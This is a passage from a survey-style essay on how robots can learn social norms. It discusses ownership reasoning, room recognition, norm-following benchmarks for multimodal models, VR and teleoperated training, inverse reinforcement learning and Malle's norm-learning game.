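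Robby was rewarded only when a norm changed from unfulfilled to fulfilled, so this design already avoided a problem that Malle's group would raise, in which a robot accumulates endless points for good behaviour. But the programmers still chose how to weigh time against norms, a choice that Malle's group would ask the community to make. An episode lasted at most 2,000 steps, so Robby could lose no more than 0.2 points by dawdling, far less than it gained by behaving properly.

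Robby's norms also had no deontic force. Each was worth the same, so if the till broke down, Robby would have no way to judge whether leaving without paying was worse than staying in the shop. The researchers wrote down some obvious rules of shopping rather than collecting norms from a community, and nobody judged Robby's conduct. They acknowledge that a real customer follows several sets of norms at once, including those against bumping into people and making too much noise.

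The method's main attraction is that a robot can reuse what it has learned. When the researchers changed the grounding so that a drill counted as the goods, Robby bought the drill without further training. They then transferred its policy to Forky, a slower robot in a larger factory yard that had to lift a moving box from a conveyor belt and take it to a disposal hatch. Forky succeeded in most episodes, while a robot trained from scratch in the yard achieved nothing significant in four million steps. However, the grounding for Forky equated paying with leaving a box at the hatch, so the transferred skill was finding one object and taking it to a certain place. That skill is useful but includes little that is specific to paying.

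### Implementation since 2020

Malle's group has since considered a different control method, the behaviour tree. *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023) examines which features of human norms a robot's architecture could reproduce, reviews earlier computational approaches and argues that behaviour trees are promising. A behaviour tree is a branching plan that a robot runs through repeatedly, checking conditions and carrying out actions in a set order. Robot engineers and game programmers already use these trees. One branch for the hospital robot might check whether it is carrying medication, have it announce itself, and only then let it enter the room.

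A tree handles order and context more naturally than a table of forces, and a nurse could probably read it and find a mistake. Graded force is harder to represent. A basic tree can rank norms by trying the more important branch first, but it does not record whether one norm is slightly or vastly more important than another. The robot would need to know this when several weak norms conflict with a strong one. The 2023 paper ends with unsolved challenges.

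Other groups are working on complete control systems. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) introduced an adaptive architecture that lets robots take social norms into account and is designed to work with different kinds of robot.

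## Connecting norms to the objects and context around the robot

A norm base helps a robot only if the robot can identify which norms apply. An office robot that clears tables may have stored "do not take other people's things" and still carry off an employee's cup because it has not identified the cup as hers.

What a robot should do with a cup depends on more than the fact that it is a cup. If the cup is disposable and somebody has finished with it, the robot should probably throw it away. If the owner has only turned away to answer the phone, the robot should leave it where it is. If the cup is in someone's bedroom, perhaps the robot should not go in to fetch it.

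A picture of an office kitchen contains hundreds of facts, such as a cup's colour, its distance from the sink and the name written on its side, and most of them have no bearing on what the robot should do. The robot has to pick out the few that matter before it knows which norm they matter to, and a better camera would not solve this problem. Researchers have approached it by having a robot ask about each kind of room, working out who owns an object, and training a model to describe what matters in an image. They did not use headsets, although some tested their systems in rendered scenes.

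### Asking about each room

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) had the humanoid robot Pepper learn rooms and norms by asking a person questions. An experimenter drove it to ten places at Penn State University: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens.

In each place, Pepper turned its head from side to side and filmed the room. A neural network trained on photographs of places converted each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar-looking scenes. Pepper grouped similar lists and stored the average of each group. When it entered another room, it compared the new images with these averages. If none was close, it reported an unknown kind of room. Otherwise, a small classifier guessed the kind. The experimenter typed the correct answer, and Pepper updated its averages and deleted the images. It also generated artificial examples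 from its stored statistics to retrain the classifier, so that learning about kitchens would not make it forget bathrooms.

Pepper recognised four of the five new kinds of room as new, and correctly identified four of the five rooms whose kind it had already seen. Learning a room took about a minute. These results are promising for a robot that had seen at most one earlier example of each kind, but ten rooms are too few to estimate its success rate reliably.

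Pepper then asked up to three yes/no questions about whether an action was permissible there. It chose at random from six actions: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. It stored the answers in a notation that Sarathy and colleagues had developed:

*N* = 𝔻_C^[α, β] *A*

*C* and *A* are again the context and the action, and 𝔻 stands for "obligatory", "forbidden" or "permissible". The numbers α and β form an interval between 0 and 1 and come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence. The lower number, α, measures how far the evidence supports the norm, and 1 − β measures how far the evidence contradicts it. The gap between α and β is what remains unknown. An interval of [1, 1] means that the action is certainly permissible, [0, 0] that it certainly is not, and [0, 1] that the robot has no evidence. With a single probability,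 a robot that has never asked and one that has heard equally good evidence on both sides could both have a value of 0.5.

In the first library, the experimenter said that talking quietly was not permissible, so Pepper stored [0, 0]. In the second, the experimenter said it was permissible, and Pepper widened the interval to [0, 0.5]. The second answer halved Pepper's certainty that talking quietly was not permissible, but did not count as support for permitting it. For being quiet in a library, Pepper ended up with [0.5, 1], presumably because it heard "yes" first. If so, the stored interval depends on which library the robot visits first.

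The published intervals also show that whenever Pepper repeated a question in a second room of the same kind, it got a different answer. Pepper could ask at most 30 questions in ten rooms. It learned 24 norms, which took at least 24 questions. Six of those norms had intervals that could only come from contradictory answers, so each took at least one more question, which accounts for all 30. The experimenter based the answers on earlier studies of norms, whose findings may have conflicted on those points. Or "library" may be too coarse a context, because one library has a silent reading room and another has group tables. A robot that stores the difference as uncertainty will hesitate in both rooms, when it should look for what distinguishes them.

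Privacy is another difficulty. Pepper learned that it was not permissible to "watch" (capture images with its camera) in a bathroom, but it had already filmed the bathroom to find out where it was.

Pepper did not act on what it had learned, a step Ayub and Wagner left to future work. Pepper also asked only about permission, so it could not distinguish norms that people insist on from those they hardly care about. The method might teach a robot that picking up cups is permissible in kitchens, but it would not identify the cup that the robot should leave alone.

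### Working out whose cup it is

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) begins with a house-cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears someone say, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker is telling the robot that the mug belongs to Casey, that it should not pick up this mug, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The paper's system, which runs on the two-armed robot Baxter, stores these as an ownership relation, a permission for one object and a general norm.

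The norms are short rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means the robot must not throw away anything someone owns. The system allows any action that no rule forbids. Ownership is a probability for each person, and these probabilities can add up to more than one, so two people can own the same cup. If the robot is 75% sure that Alexis owns a wallet, it is also 75% sure that the rule forbids throwing the wallet away. It obeys the rule if that probability exceeds a threshold the user sets. Using one threshold for every object seems crude, since wrongly throwing away a wallet is much worse than wrongly throwing away a paper cup.

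The robot first estimates who owns an object from its position, its colour and the last time each person handled it. It can then revise the estimate when someone stops it, using Bayes' rule:

*P*(Casey's | forbidden) = *P*(forbidden | Casey's) × *P*(Casey's) / *P*(forbidden)

Suppose the robot estimates a 30% chance that a cup is Casey's and a 20% chance that someone is using it, whoever owns it. Its rules forbid picking up Casey's things or a cup that someone is using. Before anyone speaks, the probability that picking up this cup is forbidden is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. When someone tells the robot to stop, the probability that the cup is Casey's rises to 1 × 0.3 / 0.44, or about 68%.

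If the robot had not known the rule about cups in use, the same calculation would have made it certain that the cup was Casey's. A robot that knows few reasons for a prohibition will therefore be too confident in the ones it knows.

The system may instead need a new rule. If someone stops the robot from throwing away an object it had classified as unowned, the object may have an owner, or throwing away such objects may be forbidden for another reason. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to weigh these explanations. Their robot looked for new rules only when more than 10% of the permissions it had received conflicted with its existing rules. Otherwise, it revised its beliefs about ownership.

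To learn a rule, the program looks for a condition that covers the forbidden objects without covering too many of the allowed ones. It also interprets spoken rules narrowly, because someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "while I'm using it", but almost never means "don't touch anybody's stuff".

The researchers tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three owners. When they told it the permissions for every block and exactly who owned each one, its rules predicted what was forbidden with 99.5% accuracy. When it had permissions for only a quarter of the blocks and ownership was uncertain, accuracy fell to 76.1%, compared with 58.3% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. In another test, the robot had to throw away everything it was permitted to and learn from its mistakes. It made about six mistakes, while a robot that learned nothing would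 have made 15. The simulation was easier than a shared kitchen because the researchers had placed each owner's blocks close together.

In a filmed demonstration, a man stopped a physical Baxter robot from throwing away a red object by saying, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then left his other red objects alone. When a second man told it to throw one of them away, it refused and apologised. Baxter had learned a norm about ownership, but it believed anyone who claimed to be the owner, so it threw the object away when the second man claimed it was his alone.

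The system also could not represent borrowing. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a simulated home. The robot gives a language model a record of who has used an object and how, along with each resident's role and occupation. The record may suggest that a computer belongs to a parent even while a child is using it. The robot then uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to form a set of plausible owners, and asks a person only if the set is large. It identified an object's owners exactly in 98.8% of cases. But the researchers supply the roles and occupations in advance, and a language model might use them to assign the saucepans to the mother in a household where the father cooks.

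In *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026), a four-legged Spot robot watches who uses what around an office. A language model then infers who owns each object, treating drinking from a mug as better evidence of ownership than standing next to it. It can also answer that an object is shared or that its owner is unknown. On a synthetic record of one office day, the system answered every question about ownership correctly, while a version without the records of who had used what answered only 33% correctly. A language model wrote the synthetic record and people checked it for plausibility, so its patterns may be clearer than those in a real office.

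These two systems are meant to carry out requests such as "bring me my cup". They could tell a robot whose cup it is looking at, but the robot would still need a norm about what it may do with other people's cups. Asking the owner also takes effort on the owner's part. In reviewing earlier work, *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of how people teach household robots about their belongings, warns that questions that help the robot learn do not necessarily save its teacher effort.

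### Following a norm that nobody mentions

Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, might find the relevant facts without a separate program for each kind. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested whether such models follow norms that nobody has mentioned. They built 550 rendered scenes with TongSim, a simulation platform. The people in these scenes were computer characters, with no human participants acting or wearing headsets.

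The scenes cover 11 everyday tasks, with 50 versions of each. In every scene, the planner can reach its goal with or without breaking a norm. In one task, it has to reach a rubbish bin across the road and can use a crosswalk or cut straight across. In another, a friend asks for help finding his ball, which is in somebody's bedroom. Other tasks involve queues, conversations, running taps and a seat that an elderly companion might need.

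The planner receives a first-person image, a copy of that image with each object numbered, a goal, and a list of 18 actions, such as picking something up, knocking on a door or speaking to someone. It has up to three rounds to plan and act. The researchers score separately whether it achieves the goal and whether it follows the norm. They count only its actions, so a planner that writes about respecting privacy and then walks into the bedroom has broken the norm.

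GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro were tested with three levels of guidance. The first level of instruction contained only the goal. The second also named a broad category of norm ("Please follow traffic rules"), and the third stated the specific rule ("Remember to use the crosswalk when crossing the road").

Without guidance, the planners achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and they did both in 20.3%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they achieved the goal and broke the norm. The broad reminder raised compliance to 43.9%, and the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. Even when given the specific rule, the planners achieved the goal and followed the norm in only 50.6% of trials.

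Compliance improved much more in some tasks than in others. When a planner had to fetch a mop and clean the floor, it never put the mop back without a reminder, but did so half the time with the specific rule. Compliance in the bedroom task rose from 0.7% to 71.3%. It hardly changed for crossing the road (37.3% without guidance and 38.7% with the rule), and in the queue it was slightly lower with the specific rule (32%) than with the broad reminder (35.3%).

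Some planners followed the rule by giving up on the task. When they had to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, the specific rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which they also achieved the goal fell from 56% to 42.7%. Zhao and colleagues used another language model to classify the failures. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of trials without guidance to 12.5% with the specific rule, while failures to reconcile the norm with the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These figures are approximate, since a researcher who checked 120 of the labels agreed with 97, and could see the model's answer while checking.

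### Descriptions and retrieved rules

The researchers then tested other kinds of guidance with Gemini 3 Pro. They described the relevant facts in the scene, retrieved general norms from a database, or had a small model write a cue from the image.

| Guidance for Gemini 3 Pro | Goal achieved | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Broad category | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
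| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Cue written from the image | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The retrieved norms came from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 entries on what is expected, normal or taboo in different settings. A program searched it using the task, location and visible objects, and gave the planner the five best matches. These norms barely improved compliance. The descriptions more than tripled compliance, although the researchers intended them to leave out the rule.

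Zhao and colleagues conclude that finding the relevant evidence in a scene is harder for these models than knowing general norms. This is plausible because the models complied much more often after a reminder as vague as "follow traffic rules", which added no information about traffic. A planner given five general norms about homes must still recognize that one of them applies to the open bedroom door.

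But the comparison exaggerates the difference. People wrote the descriptions knowing which norm each scene was testing. The description of the bedroom scene says that the ball is in someone else's bedroom and tells the planner to consider whether it should enter. The description of the scene in a friend's house says that the drink appears to be someone's personal belonging. The writers had already picked out the relevant details for the planner and come close to stating the norm. The researchers also didn't check whether the five retrieved entries were relevant, so the search may be partly responsible for the poor result.

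The cue written from the image is a fairer test, because no person selects the facts. The researchers produced it in four steps:

1. They generated 1,100 first-person images, 100 for each of the 11 tasks, separately from the test scenes.
2. They gave each image and its norm to GPT-5.4, which wrote two sentences about the scene and the norm that applied in it. People screened the results.
3. They trained a small model, NormPredictor, to write such sentences from the image alone.
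4. In the test, NormPredictor received a new image and the planner's goal, and Gemini read its sentences before planning.

One training example shows two people talking on a waterfront path and another person standing alone. The target text says not to interrupt the pair and suggests asking the person who is alone.

NormPredictor predicted the right norm in 67.3% of the test scenes. Its accuracy was 100% for giving priority to an elderly person and 34% for queues. Correct predictions did not always lead to success. For private rooms, NormPredictor was right 94% of the time, but Gemini reached the goal without breaking the norm in only 16% of those scenes.

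Gemini followed the norm 50.2% of the time when NormPredictor's cues were based on the image, 36.7% when they were produced without it, and 21.6% with no cue. The image helped, but the improvement without it suggests that NormPredictor could partly predict the norm from the goal. NormPredictor had trained on the same 11 tasks that appeared in the test. Testing it on scenes with norms outside its training would show whether it can find relevant facts or has mainly learned 11 norms.

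The scores also depend on what the researchers counted as a norm. In one task, the planner is hungry and wants to eat the bread on the table, and it complies only if it also washes the bowl afterwards. None of the planners did this without guidance, but many people would leave the bowl until later. In other tasks, a planner can comply by doing nothing. In the friend's house, it satisfies the norm about belongings as long as it picks nothing up, even if it never asks for a drink. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their norms are not culturally universal and that their scenes leave out long interactions and real sensor noise. The low figure of 24.7% is therefore good evidence that the planners overlook unstated expectations, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would offend people in a real home.

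### Real first-person video

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses real scenes. It contains 1,853 questions about what the camera wearer should do next in 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a collection of videos recorded with body-worn cameras. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud, and the wearer's own safety conflicts with the expectation to help. The model being tested chooses from five actions and then selects a justification. A language model generated most of the options, and two people checked each question.

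People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time, and only 22.1% without the video. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores do not show what current ones can do. Everyone who checked the answers was from the United States, and the right action may be different elsewhere.

Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. This is compatible with NormAct's conclusion that models have trouble with visual evidence, because a model can correctly identify an object, such as a bedroom door, and still not treat it as a reason to stop.

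Retrieval worked better here. Five similar examples raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while five random ones raised it only to 41.3%. This is probably because each example paired a situation with the appropriate action, so the program had already matched the norm to a context. With NormBank's general entries, the planner had to do that matching itself. However, the examples came from the same set as the test questions, and a robot in an unfamiliar building might not find such close matches.

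Both benchmarks give the model all the evidence it needs to choose an action, but in real life evidence arrives gradually. When someone reaches towards a cup, it may be unclear at first whether they want to drink from it, move it or hand it to the robot. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can wait for enough evidence before judging what someone intends. It has 8,000 questions about 357 first-person clips of shops, workplaces and social encounters, collected from the web. For each clip, experts marked when a social cue first appeared, when the other person's intention became clear, when the camera wearer responded and when the exchange ended. When a question is asked during the exchange, the model sees only the video up to that point. If the intention is not yet clear, the correct answer is "insufficient evidence".

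The 45 models were often good at identifying what was happening. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 93.6% on questions about who was involved and what they were attending to. But it guessed an intention in 42% of the cases where it should have waited, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 57%.

The models did worst when they had to get a whole reaction right, including whether to respond, what kind of response to give and exactly what to do or say. The best score was 14.7%, hardly better than doing nothing. Three models scored 14.4% on whole reactions and 0.126 on a separate measure of deciding whether to engage. A model that never engaged would get exactly these two scores if staying out were correct in 14.4% of cases, since it would have no further details to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that letting models reason longer did not reliably improve their results and made them worse at holding back.

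### What headset recordings could add

In these benchmarks, researchers or annotators decided which facts in a scene were relevant. Eye-tracking recordings from virtual reality could supply some of that information, because the software already stores the identity and state of every object a participant looks at.

Suppose participants have to clear the tables in a virtual office, and most leave one cup behind after looking at the name on it. As with the seated strangers in the virtual station, this suggests what the norm depends on, in this case the name. The experimenter can check by removing the name and rerunning the scene with other participants, which isn't possible with a street video. If these participants take the cup, the name made the difference. Researchers could use the results to train a system like NormPredictor on facts that changed people's behaviour, which would be better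 than relying on descriptions by someone who already knew the answer.

Gaze alone would be a less reliable guide. People look at a cup to pick it up, whoever owns it, and they may notice its owner out of the corner of an eye. They may also follow a familiar norm without looking at anything in particular. The experiment can also only reveal the importance of facts that the programmers included, such as a name on the cup or a jacket on the nearby chair.

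Researchers have begun to test whether a viewer's gaze helps models understand ordinary first-person video. Zhou and colleagues mention StreamGaze, which uses gaze in questions about events over time, and EgoGazeVQA, which uses it as a clue to the viewer's intentions. But people can intend to do things that norms forbid. For example, someone staring at the last slice of cake may intend to take it while knowing they shouldn't. NormAct, EgoNormia and AIRIS do not use gaze recorded in a headset, so they don't show whether it would help a robot find the right norm. To test this directly, researchers could train one cue-writing model with gaze recordings and another without them, then compare the two on norms absent from their training data.

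## Teaching the robot inside the virtual scene

A robot's first norm base contains only the norms people thought to list, so even a robot that recognises a kitchen may break an unlisted norm there. People then have to teach it the missing norms. They can act out everyday roles for a program to analyse, move the robot's body themselves, or correct what it proposes to do.

| Way of teaching | What people supply | Learning step | Result | Typical failure |
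|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting out roles | recordings of actions and speech | find patterns, or goals that would explain them | a model of what people usually do | treating common behaviour as required |
| Guiding the robot's body | movements made with a headset and controllers | imitate the movements | a motor skill | repeating a movement where it is unacceptable |
| Correcting proposals | objections and instructions | change a stored norm | a better norm base | changing the wrong part of the norm |

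### Acting out roles

In 2007 Jeff Orkin and Deb Roy of the MIT Media Lab put the Restaurant Game online to record people acting out a meal. The game paired strangers at ordinary computers, one as a customer and the other as a waitress, and saved their actions and typed conversation. A program then used thousands of these games to learn which actions usually go together and in what order. Orkin and Roy wanted to use these patterns to control characters in computer games.

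In a simplified version of the method, the program only counts what customers do. Suppose that after the waitress brings the bill, 95 customers in 100 pay, four leave without paying and one orders another dessert. The program will predict that the next customer will pay, but it will also rate ordering another dessert as more unusual than leaving without paying, although ordering dessert is acceptable. To learn which unusual action breaks a norm, the program would need recordings that include the waitress's protests, and it would have to recognise them as protests.

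Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues used recordings from a similar game to control a physical robot. In Mars Escape, one online player controlled an astronaut and another controlled a robot, and they had to work together to leave the planet. Neither game used headsets. In 2013 the researchers reported that they had rebuilt the task at the Museum of Science in Boston, where a robot chose its actions using the recorded games. In a survey, visitors rated it about as highly on several measures as a robot operated by a person.

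Having a player take the robot's role is useful because norms depend on roles. A recording of two astronauts would show how people treat each other, while Mars Escape shows how people behave when they imagine being a robot that helps someone. But the players were trying to win a game, and the survey measured how visitors experienced the robot, not whether it followed any community's norms.

In *VRGym*, the virtual testbed with the greeting robot, the person entered the scene wearing an Oculus headset. A depth camera tracked the person's body, so participants could wave at the robot instead of typing to it, and a dance pad let them walk through large scenes. When the robot, a virtual Baxter, detected a wave or an outstretched hand, it sent a signal to ROS, a widely used collection of software for controlling robots. A planner worked out Baxter's arm movements and sent them back to the virtual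 scene.

The experiment is weak evidence that a robot can learn manners from people in headsets. The researchers took the algorithm from earlier work on learning social responses from videos. They published pictures of Baxter waving and offering its hand but gave no success rate. They also did not explain what the ten participants' behaviour added to the robot's training. The participants may mainly have tested responses the robot had learned elsewhere.

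### Why law-abiding people reveal few prohibitions

Programs that count actions ignore what people were trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer those goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the rewards and the machine looks for the behaviour that earns the most. In the inverse version, the machine observes behaviour and looks for rewards that would make that behaviour the best choice.

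In a *VRGym* experiment, people used hand-held controllers to show a virtual robot how to grasp objects. Three inverse reinforcement learning algorithms estimated what made a grasp good, and the robot then tried to grasp unfamiliar objects. The estimated rewards covered how to hold an object, but not whether the robot should pick it up.

A basic difficulty with the method is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) attributes this observation to earlier work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. This problem is especially troublesome for prohibitions.

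Suppose a robot watches nurses walk from the front desk to the pharmacy. They can take an 8-step route along the corridor or a 6-step shortcut through a patient's room. The nurses always use the corridor. If each step costs them one point and entering the room costs a further *c* points, the corridor is the better choice only if

8 ≤ 6 + *c*, so *c* ≥ 2.

The robot can infer that something discourages nurses from using the room, but not how strongly, because a mild dislike worth two points and an absolute ban would produce the same recordings.

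Now suppose the corridor is the shorter route, with 6 steps against 8. The nurses still use it, and the condition becomes

6 ≤ 8 + *c*, so *c* ≥ −2.

The robot now has no evidence that entering the room is forbidden, because the nurses would behave the same way if entering were permitted or even slightly pleasant. Watching well-behaved people reveals a prohibition only when they give something up to obey it, which is rare for most prohibitions. Few nurses are ever tempted to read a patient's diary, so a robot could watch them for years without learning that they shouldn't.

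Virtual reality would let an experimenter create the temptation. If the shortcut took only two steps and the nurses still used the corridor, *c* would have to be at least 6. The experimenter could then shorten the route further, or add an emergency, to look for the point at which people take the shortcut. But *c* would still combine the norm with everything else that keeps nurses out of the room, such as embarrassment. A robot could not tell from this number whether nurses would object if a colleague took the shortcut.

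Players might break more rules in anonymous games, because they have little to lose. If other players protested, their responses would be useful evidence about the norm. However, some players break rules just because the game lets them, so a designer would have to separate violations that reveal a norm from those committed out of boredom.

### Guiding the robot's body through a headset

Some companies teach robots with VR equipment, but they mostly teach movement. In March 2026 the Croatian news site tportal, citing Euronews, described a training centre for humanoid robots in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Trainers wear headsets and hold controllers, and they move the robot's arms with their own while it makes coffee or does household chores. The system stores the movements online. Staff process and check the data, then load it into robots, which learn to repeat the actions without a trainer.

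The Wuhan robots learn in physical rooms rather than in a virtual scene. According to the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, the company has built living rooms, kitchens and workshops where the robots copy the trainers' movements. The headset is part of a remote control for a real robot. Training this way avoids having to transfer a skill from a simulated robot to a physical one, but the robot's mistakes can break real objects, such as a cup it drops.

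The method also takes a great deal of work. Yang Xinyi, a project manager at Data Fusion Technology, told reporters that trainers sometimes repeat one action tens of thousands of times. This repetition helps a robot cope with small differences in the position of a cup or the angle of a tap, but would teach it little about whether it should take the cup.

A recording made this way contains a norm only if the trainer follows one. Suppose trainers teach a robot to carry coffee into a meeting. If they always wait for a pause in the conversation, the robot might learn to do the same, but it could equally learn to stop for five seconds inside the door, because the recording doesn't show which part of the movement was for politeness. If some trainers interrupt and others wait, a robot trained on all the recordings may do either.

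Trainers would have to label such recordings to turn them into norms. Each label would need to include the context ("people are talking"), the action that matters ("wait before serving") and how strongly people insist on it. The recordings would also need to vary the social context. A small set of coffee-pouring demonstrations that included a guest asleep on the sofa, a guest who had refused coffee and a cup that belonged to someone else would probably teach the robot more about norms than ten thousand demonstrations in an empty living room.

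Neither news report describes labels of this kind. According to the articles, staff check the data, so a company could reject rude demonstrations at that stage. But this would remove the bad examples without teaching the robot why they were bad. If the company deleted every recording of an interruption, the robot would again have to learn not to interrupt from demonstrations in which nobody does.

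Qu Qiongbin, one of the Wuhan trainers, compared the work to teaching a child and watching it make progress. But children also do things on their own, and adults respond. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka and colleagues argue that current interest in huge collections of demonstrations overshadows this kind of teaching. When people give demonstrations and the robot then learns from them in isolation, nobody corrects its misunderstandings.

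### Correcting the robot's proposals

The norm-learning game restores this exchange by having the robot propose actions and members of the community correct them. Malle and colleagues planned to begin with text because a typed situation is much easier for a program to interpret than a hospital ward.

In the text version, a teacher first tells the robot where it is and what to do, for example that it is at the front desk and the supervising nurse has asked it to deliver Ms. Jones' medication. The robot proposes a sequence of actions. The teacher can then introduce a new variant of the context, add a norm or change a norm's deontic force. To add a norm, the teacher must choose an action from the robot's limited repertoire. Because of these restrictions, the robot does not have to recognise the ward, invent actions or interpret free conversation, and the teacher can concentrate on its norms.

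Suppose the robot proposes to enter Ms. Jones' room without saying anything. The teacher knows it should announce itself, but the mistake could have several causes. Malle and colleagues describe three kinds of error, and this example can illustrate them with invented forces.

| Error | What the robot believed | What the teacher says | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | it was making an ordinary visit, when it should be quiet | "You are delivering medication." | how the robot recognises a delivery |
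| Missing norm | it was delivering medication, but had no norm about announcing itself | "Here you also have to announce yourself." | a new entry in the norm base |
| Wrong force | entering promptly (+0.4) mattered more than announcing itself (+0.3) | "Announce yourself before you go in." | the order of the two forces |

When the robot has misidentified the context, the teacher can also point out what marks a visit as a delivery, such as the medication on the robot's tray. Otherwise the robot associates the new label with features that are present at the time, which is riskier because it may choose an irrelevant one. If every delivery in its training took place in the morning, it might treat morning visits as deliveries.

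A robot may be missing a norm. For example, it may know how to collect and deliver medication but not that painkillers require the chief physician's permission. The teacher would see that the robot plans to go straight from the front desk to the medicine cupboard and would add the missing step. Teachers will not always notice such gaps. Earlier experiments found that people tend to leave out steps when they teach robots, apparently because they assume the robot already knows them.

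Changing a force is harder than adding a norm, because people usually say which of two actions matters more but not by how much. In the example, the teacher has said only that announcing oneself should outrank entering promptly, which has a force of 0.4. The robot could satisfy this by raising "announce yourself" to 0.45 or to 0.8. If announcing itself would also break "be quiet", which has a force of 0.5, the robot would stay silent at 0.45 but speak at 0.8.

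The teacher could settle the matter by comparing announcing with being quiet, or by using a graded word such as "required". Malle and colleagues suggest both kinds of feedback. They also point out that many priorities are about the order of actions. The robot should announce itself before it enters, so the best correction may be to teach that order instead of adjusting two numbers.

A teacher can also correct the wrong error. Suppose the robot failed to recognize that it was delivering medication, but the teacher assumes it lacks the norm and adds "announce yourself" to every visit to a patient's room. The next delivery will go well, but that night the robot will announce itself when it checks on a sleeping patient. To avoid this, the teacher needs to know which context the robot inferred and which norms it considered, as well as what it proposed to do.

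The text version partly avoids this problem by telling the robot its starting context. The researchers intended later versions to interpret ordinary remarks, so that "No, we aren't in the patient room" would correct the context and "It's more important to…" would adjust a force. The robot could then make all three errors at once and would have to work out which one the teacher was correcting.

Even a correctly interpreted remark may not cover the next case. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that earlier approaches to machine ethics had not considered how to capture the purpose of a norm, which a rigid interpretation often misses. A robot that has learned to announce itself when delivering medication might do so loudly enough for visitors in the corridor to hear what Ms. Jones is taking. It would have followed the instruction but failed to respect the patient,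 which is part of the reason for the instruction.

The game also doesn't cover everything people know about a norm. *Norm learning, teaching, and change* (Malle and Chi, 2024) describes six properties of a person's representation of a norm, including how specific it is to a context, its deontic force and its prevalence. A correction in the game can change the context or the force, but the robot can't learn from "you have to announce yourself" how many of the staff do so.

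### What the game can teach about prohibitions

In the game, the robot can suggest things that no nurse would do, such as going through Ms. Jones' belongings to find her identity bracelet, and the teacher can forbid them at once.

However, people have to see a bad proposal before they can object to it. Malle and colleagues expected teachers to offer prescriptions more readily than prohibitions, as participants in their earlier experiments had done. If the robot proposes only sensible plans, it may learn few prohibitions during the game. It needs to deliberately propose unusual actions, preferably those that would do the most harm if they turned out to be forbidden.

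The robot has to ask more questions as the number of contexts grows. The researchers planned to start with about a dozen contexts, such as hallways and patient rooms. With 12 contexts and, say, 30 possible actions, the robot would have 360 combinations to check. If each context had three variants, with a doctor, a visitor or nobody else present, the number would rise to 1,080. Many answers would be the same, so a robot that could generalise would need to ask far fewer questions. But it would have to know which differences matter, such as whether a visitor's presence changes the norm about discussing a patient's illness.

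Collecting answers from many teachers could also show where they disagree. Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot look for contradictions in the feedback it receives and ask for clarification. People might then notice biases or inconsistencies in their own norms. A game that stores norms explicitly has an advantage here over training on demonstrations, because a robot could point to two conflicting norms, but a conflict between thousands of recorded movements would be much harder to explain.

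### Moving the game into virtual reality

Malle and colleagues wanted a VR version because a written description leaves out much of what people use to recognise a norm. "You are in a patient's room" omits details such as a drawn curtain, a crying visitor or a robot blocking the door. A teacher who sees these details may correct the robot without first thinking of a rule about them.

Teachers in headsets could look around the virtual ward by turning their heads, but the researchers planned for them to begin as observers rather than patients or nurses. The robot would keep the norms and actions it had learned in the text version. In the more demanding versions, it would also have to recognise the context from the virtual scene, and the teacher could correct it in ordinary language.

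A teacher watching the robot would probably notice mistakes that are hard to spot in a typed plan. "Enter the room" may seem acceptable until the robot comes through the door at full speed. But an observer in the corner might still miss problems that a patient would notice, such as the robot leaning over someone in the virtual bed during a delivery.

The 2020 paper described the VR version as under development. Chi's publication list (2024) includes several later papers on teaching norms to robots, but none has a title that describes a test of the norm-learning game in VR. Someone may still have run such a test, since the list covers only one co-author's work. The best available evidence about the game comes from computer simulations of teaching and from experiments in which people taught a simulated robot.

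### Learning from both instructions and ratings

A simulation can correct a robot far more often than a human teacher can. In *VRGym*, a virtual robot that received an automatic penalty for hitting a wall needed about 10,000 attempts to learn to reach the end of a maze without collisions. A nurse would not correct a robot's delivery that many times, so a robot that learns from people has to make good use of each correction.

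Hsiung and colleagues combined two common forms of teaching in one algorithm. A teacher could tell the robot the right action or score what it had just done. The researchers tested the algorithm with computer programs instead of human teachers and used no headsets.

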